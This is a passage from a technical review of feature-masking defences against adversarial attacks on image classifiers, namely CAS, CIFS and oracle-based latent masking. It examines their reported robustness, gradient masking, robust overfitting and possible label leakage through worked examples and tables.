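This auxiliary classifier does the same job as the network's final classifier, but earlier and with its own weights. Bai and colleagues treat the weight $M_{jk}$ as the importance of channel $k$ to class $j$. The module picks one class $c$, multiplies every value in channel $k$ by $M_{ck}$, and passes the result to the next layer. The choice of $c$ differs between training and testing:

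$$c=\begin{cases}y & \text{in training (the true label)},\\ \arg\max_j a_j & \text{at test time (the auxiliary prediction).}\end{cases}$$

The name is a little misleading, because the module can do more than suppress channels. The formula doesn't restrict the weights to between 0 and 1. A weight of 3 amplifies a channel, and a negative weight reverses its sign, so a channel that counts against the chosen class reaches the next layer as negative numbers.

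Training minimises the final classifier's loss and the auxiliary losses together:

$$L=L_{\text{final}}+\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}L_{\text{aux},s},$$

where $S$ is the number of modules and β sets how much they count. PGD-10 on the same joint loss supplies the training images. In a ResNet-18, one module after the last of the four blocks worked best. After the second block, it reduced clean accuracy to 71.89% and accuracy under PGD-20 to 40.26%. Bai and colleagues suggest that shallow layers give a poor estimate of a channel's importance to a class.

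### Gains and warning signs

Bai and colleagues report the following accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training in the conference version of their paper, which they revised in January 2022. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images. NAttack is a black-box attack that queries the network, here up to 20,000 times per image, to learn which perturbations are likely to fool it. Bai and colleagues ran it on 1,000 test images.

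| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) | NAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 | 45.05 |
| Adversarial training with CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 | 83.32 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 | 49.25 |
| TRADES with CAS | 85.83 | 65.21 | 55.99 | 67.17 | 79.42 |
| MART | 82.16 | 63.91 | 52.67 | 49.44 | 49.05 |
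| MART with CAS | 86.95 | 63.64 | 54.37 | 63.16 | 81.93 |

Adding CAS to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.4 points. Even on these figures, the gap between the two stayed at about 38 points.

The high accuracy of the network with CAS under NAttack can't be a measure of its robustness. PGD-20 had already fooled this network on more than half of the test images, so adversarial examples exist for most of them, but NAttack didn't find them. On the network without CAS, NAttack was slightly more effective than PGD-20. Something about CAS makes it hard for an attacker who sees only the final scores to find adversarial examples.

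The Carlini-Wagner attack has a similar problem. On the network trained with TRADES and CAS, it left accuracy higher than FGSM did, even though it takes many steps and FGSM takes one. In another test, on the adversarially trained network with CAS, an averaged PGD attack with 100 steps left accuracy at 53.20% and an EOT attack left it at 56.47%, although PGD-20 had lowered it to 48.88% with far less computation.

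Bai and colleagues attribute the high figures to larger margins. They argue that CAS moves the classes further apart in the penultimate layer, which makes it harder for attacks that use a margin loss, such as Carlini-Wagner and NAttack, to succeed. But a larger margin between scores protects an image only if the attacker has to cross all of it, and in a CAS network the attacker may be able to avoid that by exploiting the module.

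They also offer two checks against gradient masking. In the first, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 79.15% to 2.48% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. This rules out complete masking, but an attack can succeed almost everywhere at a large budget and still miss many adversarial examples at 8/255. In the second, they kept the auxiliary classifier but removed the multiplication. Accuracy under PGD-20 dropped to 44.20%, so the gain depends on rescaling the channels. That fits their explanation, but accuracy would also drop if the rescaling had been misleading the attack.

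### Moving the attack from the output to the module

Yan and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 with CAS and let the attacker choose how much to target the auxiliary classifiers. Their attack increases

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,L_{\text{final}}+\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}L_{\text{aux},s}.$$

With β = 0, the attack targets only the final output. As β grows, it focuses more on the modules. Separate attacks also targeted each of the two modules. The network's clean accuracy was 86.73%, almost the same as in the original paper.

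| Target of the attack on CAS | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only (β = 0) | 88.45 | 88.24 |
| β = 0.1 | 61.36 | 62.40 |
| β = 1 | 52.86 | 56.02 |
| β = 2 | 49.76 | 50.62 |
| β = 10 | 47.47 | 47.70 |
| β = 100 | 47.04 | 46.74 |
| Both modules, not the output | 47.06 | 46.55 |
| First module only | 45.29 | 43.22 |
| Second module only | 87.87 | 87.72 |
| *Plain adversarial training, for comparison* | 46.62 | 44.72 |

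The first row is not a valid measure of robustness. The network was 1.72 points more accurate under attack than on clean images, a difference of 172 images out of 10,000, so an attacker would have caused more errors by leaving the images unchanged.

At β = 2, CAS has 49.76% accuracy under PGD-20, close to the 48.88% that Bai and colleagues measured with a similar attack on a joint loss. CAS seems to add about three points to plain adversarial training here. The gain disappears as the attack puts more weight on the modules. When the attack targets only the first module, CAS is 1.3 points worse than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 and 1.5 points worse under PGD-100.

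More steps also made the attack weaker at some settings. At β = 1, accuracy rose from 52.86% after 20 steps to 56.02% after 100. Extra steps should not weaken a sound attack, but here part of each step follows the gradient of the final loss, which points in an unhelpful direction.

Attacking the second module alone had no useful effect, so an attack on both modules wastes half of its loss on a part of the network that hardly influences the label.

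Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, found that other defences were also vulnerable through their inner layers. They trained their own classifiers on these layers and attacked the classifiers, which broke several networks that had resisted PGD on the final output. With CAS, the attacker doesn't need to train such a classifier, because the defence includes one.

### How a discrete choice of class hides the gradient

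The mask's weights depend on the image only through the predicted class $c$. A small change to the pixels usually doesn't change $c$, so the derivative of the mask is zero almost everywhere, and automatic differentiation treats the mask as a constant. The attacker therefore learns from the gradient how to lower the correct class's score under the current mask, but not how to make the network switch to another mask.

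A network with two classes and two channels shows how much this can matter. The auxiliary weights are 1 and −2 for cat, and −1 and 2 for dog. The final classifier has weights of 1 and −1 for cat, and −1 and 1 for dog. In the auxiliary classifier, the lead of cat over dog is

$$2h_1-4h_2.$$

If this is positive, the module applies the cat weights and the final classifier receives $h_1$ and $-2h_2$. The two minus signs on the second channel cancel, so the final lead of cat is

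$$2h_1+4h_2,$$

which can't be negative, because activations can't be. If the module applies the dog weights instead, the final lead is the same number with a minus sign. The final classifier therefore always repeats the auxiliary prediction. Suppose an attacker can shift each activation of a cat image by up to 0.3:

| Case | Activations | Auxiliary lead of cat | Mask | Final lead of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
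| Clean image | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.4 | cat | 3.6 |
| Attack on the final output | 0.7, 0.1 | 1.0 | cat | 1.8 |
| Attack on the auxiliary classifier | 0.7, 0.7 | −1.4 | dog | −4.2 |

An attacker who follows the final loss lowers both activations. This halves the final lead but increases the auxiliary classifier's confidence that the image shows a cat. An attacker who follows the auxiliary loss lowers the first activation and raises the second, and the network then classifies the image as "dog" by a large margin.

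An attack on the final output can correct a mistake. For example, a picture of a dog might produce activations of 1.0 and 0.45. The auxiliary lead of cat is then 0.2, so the network wrongly classifies the picture as a cat. To strengthen the error, the attacker raises both activations by 0.3, which increases the final lead of cat under the cat mask. But the auxiliary lead falls to 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4, so the mask switches and the network classifies the picture correctly. A similar effect may explain why accuracy rose from 86.73% to 88.45%, although Yan and colleagues didn't test this.

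Query attacks on the final scores face the same obstacle. If an attacker gradually moves the cat's activations from (1.0, 0.4) towards (0.7, 0.7), cat's final lead first rises from 3.60 to 3.73. Then the mask switches and the lead falls to −3.73. An attack that keeps only changes that lower the lead would reject the early steps and not reach the switching point. This would explain NAttack's poor results, provided the perturbations it samples rarely cross that point by chance.

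Training makes this arrangement likely because the module always applies the true class's weights, so the final classifier never trains on an image with the wrong mask. The mask reveals the label, and the final classifier can learn to recognise the mask instead of the object. Bai and colleagues observed that a module near the end of the network makes predictions very similar to the final ones.

This is a case of shattered gradients, which an attacker could get around with BPDA. On the backward pass, the attacker could replace the chosen class's weights with an average of all classes' weights, each multiplied by the class's auxiliary probability. That average changes smoothly with the image. Attacking the auxiliary loss directly is simpler and worked well enough in the retest.

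### Conflicting measurements of CAS

The retest is not conclusive, because Yan and colleagues attacked a network they had trained themselves. They used two modules and 120 epochs, whereas the original results come from a ResNet-18 trained with one module for 200 epochs. The baselines nearly match, with plain adversarial training scoring 46.62% in the retest and 46.50% in the original.

Bai and colleagues also tested an attack on the module. When PGD-20 used only the auxiliary loss, accuracy was 47.99%, 0.9 points lower than under the joint loss but 1.5 points above plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy in this test was 84.95%, not 86.79%, so they probably scored the module's own predictions rather than the network's final labels. If the final labels mostly follow the module's predictions, the two scores should differ little.

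They ran a second attack, Margin Decomposition, which follows the two terms of the margin separately. It reduced accuracy to 49.56% with the joint loss and to 46.27% with the auxiliary loss alone, compared with 43.35% for plain adversarial training. Both groups found that targeting the module makes the attack stronger, but they disagree on whether any of the gain remains under the stronger attack.

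In the original paper, accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher with CAS than without it. At the end of training, it was 44.74% with CAS and 41.90% without. At the best checkpoint the figures were 47.40% and 46.58%, and for TRADES they were 48.40% and 48.28%. Bai and colleagues don't say whether AutoAttack received the final scores, the auxiliary scores or a combination. This matters a lot because the network's accuracy under PGD-20 ranges from 45% to 88% depending on the target.

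In *FACM*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested CAS on a WideResNet-16-4 they trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. They propose a rival defence, so they had no incentive to make CAS look good, but their figures show the same pattern as the retest by Yan and colleagues.

| Attack | TRADES (%) | TRADES with CAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.98 | 80.92 |
| PGD-20 | 51.83 | 46.92 |
| AutoAttack | 47.2 | 42.7 |
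| Square (budget 0.05, 1,000 images) | 34.4 | 65.2 |
| NAttack (200 images) | 69 | 80 |

With CAS, the network did 4.5 points worse under AutoAttack and much better under the two query attacks. The query results don't make up for the loss, because a defence should be judged by the strongest attack. The white-box figures are far below 88%, which suggests that these attacks reached the auxiliary classifier as well as the final output.

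The evidence leans against CAS. Two other groups found that it lowers robustness, and its own developers report AutoAttack gains at the best checkpoint of only 0.8 points with ordinary adversarial training, 0.1 with TRADES and 1.4 with MART.

### Weighting channels for two classes at once

CIFS also uses an auxiliary classifier, but combines the two most likely classes before computing the mask. It works in three steps.

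First, a small probe network predicts the class from the current layer's activations. In a ResNet-18, Yan and colleagues place one probe after the last residual block and another after the second-to-last. The later probe is a single linear layer, while the earlier one has a hidden layer because the classes are harder to separate there. Using the network's own remaining layers for this prediction instead would mean differentiating through a gradient during training, and through gradients of gradients with several modules, which tends to make training unstable.

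Second, the module finds the classes with the two highest probe scores, $p_a$ and $p_b$, and measures how much each channel contributes to their sum. If $\delta_k$ is a small amount added to every value in channel $k$, the channel's relevance is

$$g_k=\frac{\partial (p_a+p_b)}{\partial \delta_k}.$$

In training, the true label replaces the top prediction. Third, a softmax turns the relevances into multipliers:

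$$m_k=\frac{e^{g_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{g_i/T}},$$

with $T=1$. The multipliers are always positive, so CIFS can't reverse a channel's sign as CAS can. The module multiplies each channel by its $m_k$ and passes the result on.

For example, suppose the probe ranks cat and dog highest, and a network has three channels with these weights:

| Channel | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Relevance | Multiplier |
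|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.908 |
| Whiskers | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.082 |
| Ship's hull | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0.010 |

The mask nearly removes the hull channel, which an attacker might have used to get the cat classified as a ship. If the attack moves dog into first place and leaves cat in second, the sum $p_a+p_b$ contains the same two classes, so the mask doesn't change and the final classifier can still output "cat". This is the main advantage over CAS, where the same swap would replace the cat mask with a dog mask. The swap is common because attacks often push the true class only to second place.

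However, the mask also favours features that the top two classes share. Fur gets a multiplier eleven times as large as the one for whiskers, although whiskers help to tell a cat from a dog and fur hardly does. Later layers train together with the module, so they can compensate with larger weights. Still, the mask mainly helps against classes outside the top two, and the choice between the top two depends on the rest of the network.

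CIFS also still contains a discrete choice. The relevances from a linear probe are sums of two classes' weights, so with ten classes the last module has only 45 possible masks and switches abruptly between them. As in CAS, the gradient doesn't reflect these switches.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes by using one, two or three. In each case, they attacked the probe with PGD-20, measured the probe's accuracy and the final accuracy, and then searched for the most damaging mixture of losses.

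| Classes in the mask | Clean (%) | Probe under attack on probe (%) | Final output under attack on probe (%) | Final output under strongest mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With one class, all three accuracies under attack are identical, so, as Yan and colleagues conclude, fooling the probe is enough to fool the whole network. This supports the idea that the final classifier in CAS just repeats the module's prediction, although the two defences compute their masks differently. With two classes, the final classifier still classified about 6% of the images correctly after the attack had fooled the probe, but clean accuracy was nearly four points lower than with one class.

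### How well CIFS resists the same attacks

Yan and colleagues tested their own defence, CIFS, against the full range of attack weights. Under PGD-20, its accuracy was 52.64% when they attacked only the final output and 51.23% at β = 2, the most damaging setting. When they attacked single modules, accuracy was 54.96% and 52.30%. These figures differ by less than four points, while those for CAS differ by 43, so CIFS doesn't hide the gradient in the same obvious way.

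The reported 51.23% is the lowest result for the whole test set at any single weight. It would probably be lower if an image counted as robust only when it was classified correctly under attack at every weight.

The table below shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. The AutoAttack column comes from a reduced version that runs only one Auto-PGD attack and Square, on 2,000 images.

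| Defence | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Reduced AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.56 | 46.62 | 45.95 | 44.72 | 44.00 |
| CAS | 86.73 | 45.29 | 44.18 | 43.22 | 42.70 |
| CIFS | 83.86 | 51.23 | 50.16 | 48.70 | 46.20 |

The advantage of CIFS shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 4.6 points under PGD-20 to 4.0 under PGD-100 and 2.2 (44 images in 2,000) under the reduced AutoAttack. Some of the gain is probably real, because Square doesn't depend on gradients, but the full AutoAttack or an attack that smooths the choice of mask could reduce it further.

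The shape of the mask also affected the result. Yan and colleagues tried a steep sigmoid that sets irrelevant channels almost to zero and leaves relevant ones unchanged. It reached 49.87% accuracy under PGD-20. Softplus, which grows with relevance, reached 50.38%, and the softmax reached 51.23%. Suppressing harmful channels therefore brought most of the improvement, and strengthening the most relevant ones added a little more. With the softmax, accuracy on cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3%, which is still very low.

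Yang, Lin and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with CIFS and measured 54.66% accuracy under PGD-20. That is higher than Yan and colleagues measured for any of their own CIFS networks, so the attack Yang, Lin and colleagues used was probably weaker. They don't give an AutoAttack figure for the network or test a plain ResNet-18 under the same conditions, so their results don't confirm that CIFS improves on adversarial training.

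### Comparing the last epoch with the best one

All the gains in that table are measured at the last epoch, when plain adversarial training is past its peak. Yan and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. The plain ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 peaked at 50.64% around epoch 75. Its training loss kept falling after that, but its robust accuracy on test images dropped to 46.62% by epoch 120. Researchers call this robust overfitting. With CIFS, robust accuracy peaked around epoch 90 and then stayed almost level.

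A fair comparison should therefore also include the best epoch of each network. These are the accuracies under PGD-100, the strongest attack for which Yan and colleagues report both:

| Network and data | Epoch | Plain (%) | CIFS (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | last | 44.72 | 48.70 | +4.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | best | 49.47 | 49.76 | +0.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | last | 47.08 | 51.51 | +4.4 |
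| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | best | 54.17 | 52.03 | −2.1 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | last | 45.81 | 47.49 | +1.7 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | best | 47.59 | 48.36 | +0.8 |

The CIFS paper in one sentence gives the WideResNet's last-epoch accuracy as 48.74%, but this is a figure for the ResNet-18. The appendix and the conference slides by Yan and colleagues both give 51.51% for the WideResNet.

On CIFAR-10, a plain ResNet-18 stopped at its best epoch has almost the same robustness as one with CIFS, and slightly higher clean accuracy (83.63% compared with 82.46%). For the larger WideResNet, the plain version is clearly better. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces the network's capacity by suppressing channels. This would also explain why it overfits less, since a network that relies on a few channels is less able to memorise its training images.

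The CIFS paper favours comparing networks at their last epochs because they are so prone to overfitting. This is partly justified, because choosing the best epoch by its test accuracy overstates the accuracy of both networks, and a defence that doesn't need careful stopping is convenient. But anyone can set aside some training images and stop training when robust accuracy on them begins to fall, and CIFS offers little improvement over this on CIFAR-10.

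Overfitting also explains some of the gains from CAS. On SVHN, Bai and colleagues report that CAS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.55% to 51.98% at the last checkpoint, but only from 53.07% to 54.78% at the best checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-20 gain was about 2.4 points at both checkpoints, so overfitting can't explain it, and the choice of attack target is the likelier reason.

The benefit of CIFS also depends on the training method. Adding CIFS to friendly adversarial training, which starts with weak adversarial examples and makes them stronger over time, raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 45.35% to 49.52% at the last epoch. Adding it to TRADES lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. Plain TRADES, which changes only the training loss, was about as robust as CIFS with ordinary adversarial training.

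## Selecting consistent features when the clean image is known

CAS and CIFS both depend on a class prediction that an attacker can influence. Another approach is to measure how much each activation changes when the image changes, and to drop the activations that change most. Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Less is More*, a workshop paper. They began with an oracle, a hypothetical procedure with access to the clean version of every attacked image. With this oracle, a ResNet-18 classified attacked CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as clean ones.

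### Measuring how far each activation moves

Let $z_i(x)$ be the $i$-th penultimate activation for a clean image $x$, and $z_i(x')$ the same activation for its attacked version. The consistency measure is the size of the change:

$$\sigma_i=|z_i(x')-z_i(x)|.$$

An activation with a small $\sigma_i$ is consistent. The oracle ranks all 512 activations by σ and returns a mask that removes the $k$ largest changes:

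$$s_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \sigma_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The final classifier then receives $s_i z_i$ instead of $z_i$. Ozfatura and colleagues call this latent masking, and at test time they apply the same mask to the attacked image and its clean original. In the main experiment $k$ is 50, which leaves 462 activations.

In the five-channel picture of a cat, the changes are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. With $k=2$ the oracle removes channels 4 and 5, which restores the label "cat". A mask based on the predicted class, "dog", could strengthen those channels instead. The values of σ don't depend on the prediction, and they differ between two pictures of cats, whereas the multipliers Yan and colleagues use in the last module of CIFS are the same for any two images with the same top two classes.

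Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019) had already used nearly the same quantity in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*. They define a feature's vulnerability as its absolute change under attack, averaged over the whole dataset. During training, they penalise the network's average vulnerability and learn a drop probability for each channel. If an attack changes a channel by 0.6 on half of the images and not at all on the others, the channel's vulnerability is 0.3 for every image. The oracle measures the change on each image separately, so it could remove the channel only on the images where it changed.

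However, σ measures only how much an activation changes, not how much information it carries. A channel that is zero on both images has σ = 0, so it counts as perfectly consistent even though it contributes nothing to any logit.

### Accuracy with the oracle's mask

Ozfatura and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 for 120 epochs on PGD-10 examples and tested it with PGD-20, both at a budget of 8/255. They also separated the effect of the mask in training from its effect at test time. These are the CIFAR-10 results at the last epoch with $k=50$:

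| Mask in training | Mask at test time | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.33 | 84.68 |
| Yes | Yes | 81.63 | 83.18 |
| Yes | No | 44.66 | 80.31 |
| No | Yes | 39.3 | 84.54 |

Using the mask throughout raises robust accuracy by 34.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The gain in robust accuracy is still 33.5 points when both networks are taken from their best epoch, so robust overfitting doesn't explain it. In the third row, the network trained with the mask but tested without it does worse than plain adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, so training with the oracle's mask doesn't make the network itself more robust.

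The last row is harder to explain, because removing the activations that an attack changed most seems like it should help. Ozfatura and colleagues suggest that a network trained without the mask memorises inconsistent features, which are useful on attacked images but may act as noise on clean ones. A simpler reason may also be that an attack can weaken an activation that supports the true class without removing all of its support. If the attack reduces a strong cat channel from 2.0 to 1.0, that channel may have the largest change of all, and deleting it also removes the remaining 1.0 of support for cat. Clean images usually have wider margins, so they are more likely to be classified correctly after losing that support.

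The appendix of *Less is More* varies $k$ and adds label smoothing, which moves a share γ of the target probability from the correct class to all classes equally. With γ = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Ozfatura and colleagues introduced it because the selected features can differ between images of the same class, and cross-entropy would otherwise push the classifier to rely too confidently on whichever features remain. This is a selection of their results:

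| Dataset | Activations removed | γ | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | 47.33 | 84.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 0 | 84.7 | 86.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 81.17 | 84.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1 | 89.02 | 89.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 0.05 | 78.1 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 0 | 23.87 | 58.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0 | 49.94 | 66.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75 | 0 | 54.8 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 | 60.55 | 66.91 |
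| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.1 | 41.74 | 58.19 |

The 89.02% is the best of twelve CIFAR-10 settings, and *Less is More* gives no figure for plain adversarial training with label smoothing for comparison. The results also vary erratically. With 75 activations removed on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is 84.7% without smoothing, 78.1% at γ = 0.05 and 88.76% at γ = 0.1. With only one figure per setting, we can't tell how much of this variation is chance. But the overall effect is far too large to be chance, since every masked CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy above 78%, and every masked CIFAR-100 network is at least 16 points above the plain one.

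### Why the two accuracies nearly match

Ozfatura and colleagues take the match between clean and robust accuracy as evidence that a consistent subset of features can close the gap. But the mask removes the largest differences between two vectors before the test compares them, so the masking itself produces some of the agreement.

Let $d_i$ again be the difference between the true class's weight and a rival's weight on activation $i$. The two images share a mask and the biases cancel, so the masked margins $m$ differ by at most

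$$|m(x)-m(x')|\;\le\sum_{i\,\text{kept}}|d_i|\,\sigma_i\;\le\;\sigma_{(k+1)}\,\lVert d\rVert_1.$$

Here $\sigma_{(k+1)}$ is the largest change that the oracle leaves in place, and $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weight differences. If the network classifies the masked clean image correctly, and its margin over every other class exceeds this limit, it must also classify the masked attacked image correctly.

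For the cat, the masked clean margin is 2.25. The kept channels have changes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and weight differences of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, so the first sum is 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.51. The attacked margin therefore can't fall below 2.25 − 0.51 = 1.74, and it equals 1.74 here because all three changes reduce the margin. The second limit is looser, at 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6, but it still guarantees the label because it is less than 2.25.

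This calculation does not require the kept activations to be useful. If the oracle removed all 512, the network would give every image the same label, so the gap would be zero and accuracy would be about 10%. A small gap is therefore weak evidence for the method, and the accuracy of over 80% is more informative.

The CIFAR-100 results fit this account. Removing more activations lowers $\sigma_{(k+1)}$, which should bring the two accuracies closer. Without label smoothing, the gap is 16.3 points with 50 activations removed, 15.1 with 75 and 6.4 with 100. At each of the other three values of γ, the gap is also smaller with 100 removed than with 50.

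The construction is only part of the explanation. When Ozfatura and colleagues applied the mask only at test time, the same limit held, but the gap was 45 points, wider than the 37 points without a mask. The limit can be too loose to guarantee anything in a real network. If the 462 kept activations had an average weight difference of 0.1 and each could move by up to 0.05, the margin could change by 2.3, enough to change the labels of many images.

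So training with the mask must have changed the network in a way that made the limit matter. It may have made the kept activations more stable, or it may have concentrated the attack's effect in the 50 activations that the oracle deletes. The robust accuracy without the mask suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. It is 44.66% with all 512 activations in use, which means attacks succeed about as often as they do on a plain network, so most of the damage seems to pass through those 50.

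### What the attack was aimed at

*Less is More* doesn't say whether PGD differentiates through the mask, and the meaning of the 81.63% depends on this. PGD may have attacked the network without a mask, with the oracle comparing the finished image with the clean one afterwards. In that case, the attack targeted a different network from the one under test. Or the oracle may have computed a new mask at every step. The attack would then follow the gradient of the masked network, but, as with k-winners-take-all, that gradient wouldn't show which change to the image would switch the mask.

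An attacker who understands the rule can try to influence what the oracle deletes. Suppose the attacker of the cat picture still raises channels 4 and 5 by 0.7 each, but now also lowers channels 1 and 2 by 0.8 each:

| Attack | Changes in channels 1 to 5 | Removed | Masked clean margin | Masked attacked margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 4 and 5 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Aimed at the mask | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 1 and 2 | −0.34 | −2.13 |

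The oracle now deletes the two channels that best support "cat", and the network labels the attacked image "dog". It also labels the clean image "dog", because it uses the same mask on both. It is unknown whether the earlier layers of a real network allow such a change. But the example shows that the clean accuracy of 83.18% depends on a mask that the attack helped to choose, unlike ordinary clean accuracy. A different attack could therefore change it even if the clean images stayed the same. Both accuracies could fall together, and the small gap between them wouldn't reveal the drop.

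### Whether the mask gives away the class

PGD uses the true label to change the image, and the oracle's deletions depend on the result. The pattern of deletions might therefore reveal the true label to the classifier. Ozfatura and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which is inferred from their figures and how they built the mask, and still needs a direct test.

A small network shows how far it could go. One picture of a cat and one of a dog both produce the activations 1.0 and 1.0, so no classifier could tell them apart from their activations. The weights are −1 and 1 for cat, and 1 and −1 for dog. An attacker can raise an activation by 0.6 or lower it by 0.3, and the oracle removes the activation that changes more.

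| True class | Clean activations | Attacked activations | Removed | Lead of true class, clean | Lead of true class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.6, 0.7 | first | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Dog | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.7, 1.6 | second | 2.0 | 1.4 |

To make the cat picture look like a dog, the attacker raises the first activation, which supports dog. The oracle deletes it and leaves only the activation that supports cat. The reverse happens with the dog picture. Clean and robust accuracy are both 100%, although the activations contain no information about the class. Without the mask, the network could only guess on clean images and would get both attacked ones wrong.

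Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) give a reason to expect something similar in real networks. In *The Odds are Odd*, they prove that if an attacker could set the penultimate activations directly, the best attack would move them along the difference between the target class's weights and the true class's weights. The activations with the largest weight differences would then move most, and which activations these are depends on both classes. Real attackers can change only the pixels, but on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, they found that the shifts PGD caused in the activations lined up with this direction much more closely than shifts caused by random noise.

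They also recovered the original class from such traces. Their method adds noise to an image and checks which classes' scores rise, because noise partly undoes the attack. On a WideResNet whose accuracy under PGD was 2.6%, the corrected predictions were right for 92.7% of attacked images. The method isn't a sound defence, because later white-box attacks exposed flaws in the test, according to *Beware the Black-Box*, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes ways to bypass it. But the result shows that the shift under an ordinary PGD attack can contain enough information to identify the true class, even without the clean image.

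The mask can certainly hold this information, since choosing 50 activations out of 512 can convey up to about 232 bits and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3. Research on explaining predictions has found leaks of this kind in practice. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only masks that marked which pixels an explanation method had selected, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Researchers still use the evaluation that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce this problem, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

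Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $v$ the masked input, then

$$I(v;C)=I(v;C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid v),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term is what the remaining values add once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third corrects for the part of the mask's information that one can't read off the masked input. It disappears when every deletion is visible, as it nearly was when they replaced pixels with a fixed value. Deleted activations are less obvious, because a ReLU network also produces zeros of its own. But the oracle deletes the activations that moved most, and these can't have been zero on both images, so an unexpected zero could still be a clue.

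### Signs of a leak in the results

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that features selected using the true label can predict that label better than the full set. For example, deleting the word "denies" from a hospital note about chest pain can make a readmission look much more likely than the whole note does. The paper also proves that features selected using only the input can't, on average, predict the label better than the full set. Accuracy above the unmasked baseline is therefore a warning sign that the selection used more than the input.

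Several of the oracle results are higher than the clean accuracy without the mask. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy with the mask exceeds the plain network's 58.97% in eleven of twelve settings, and reaches 69.9% without label smoothing. The best robust accuracy, 60.55%, is also above the plain network's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing 75 activations without label smoothing raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points. For the network trained with $k=50$, clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher with the mask than without it.

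None of this proves a leak. The results of Jethani and colleagues apply to an ideal predictor, judged by the probability it gives the correct label, and real networks fall short of that. Deleting activations may reduce overfitting, as dropout can. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, and if the oracle removes most of the attack's effect, the network trains on an easier problem and may lose less accuracy. That could explain much of the CIFAR-100 gain. Another possible explanation for the 2.9 points is that a network always trained with a mask does badly when it receives all 512 activations.

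In five of the twelve CIFAR-10 settings, the network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, by up to 2.7 points. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) saw the same reversal in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and named it label leaking. Their networks, trained on single-step attacks, learned to recognise the regular changes that an attack makes when it uses the true label. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, so it probably doesn't carry over directly to PGD. However, the oracle's mask would be another way for the label to leak, and their experiments had no such mask. The reversal could also come from an attack that ignores the mask, or from training only on attacked images.

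### A mask chosen without the label

One could test for a leak by taking the mask from a perturbation that doesn't use the true label, both in training and at test time. Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. In the two-picture example, the mask would then reveal only the network's guess, and accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%.

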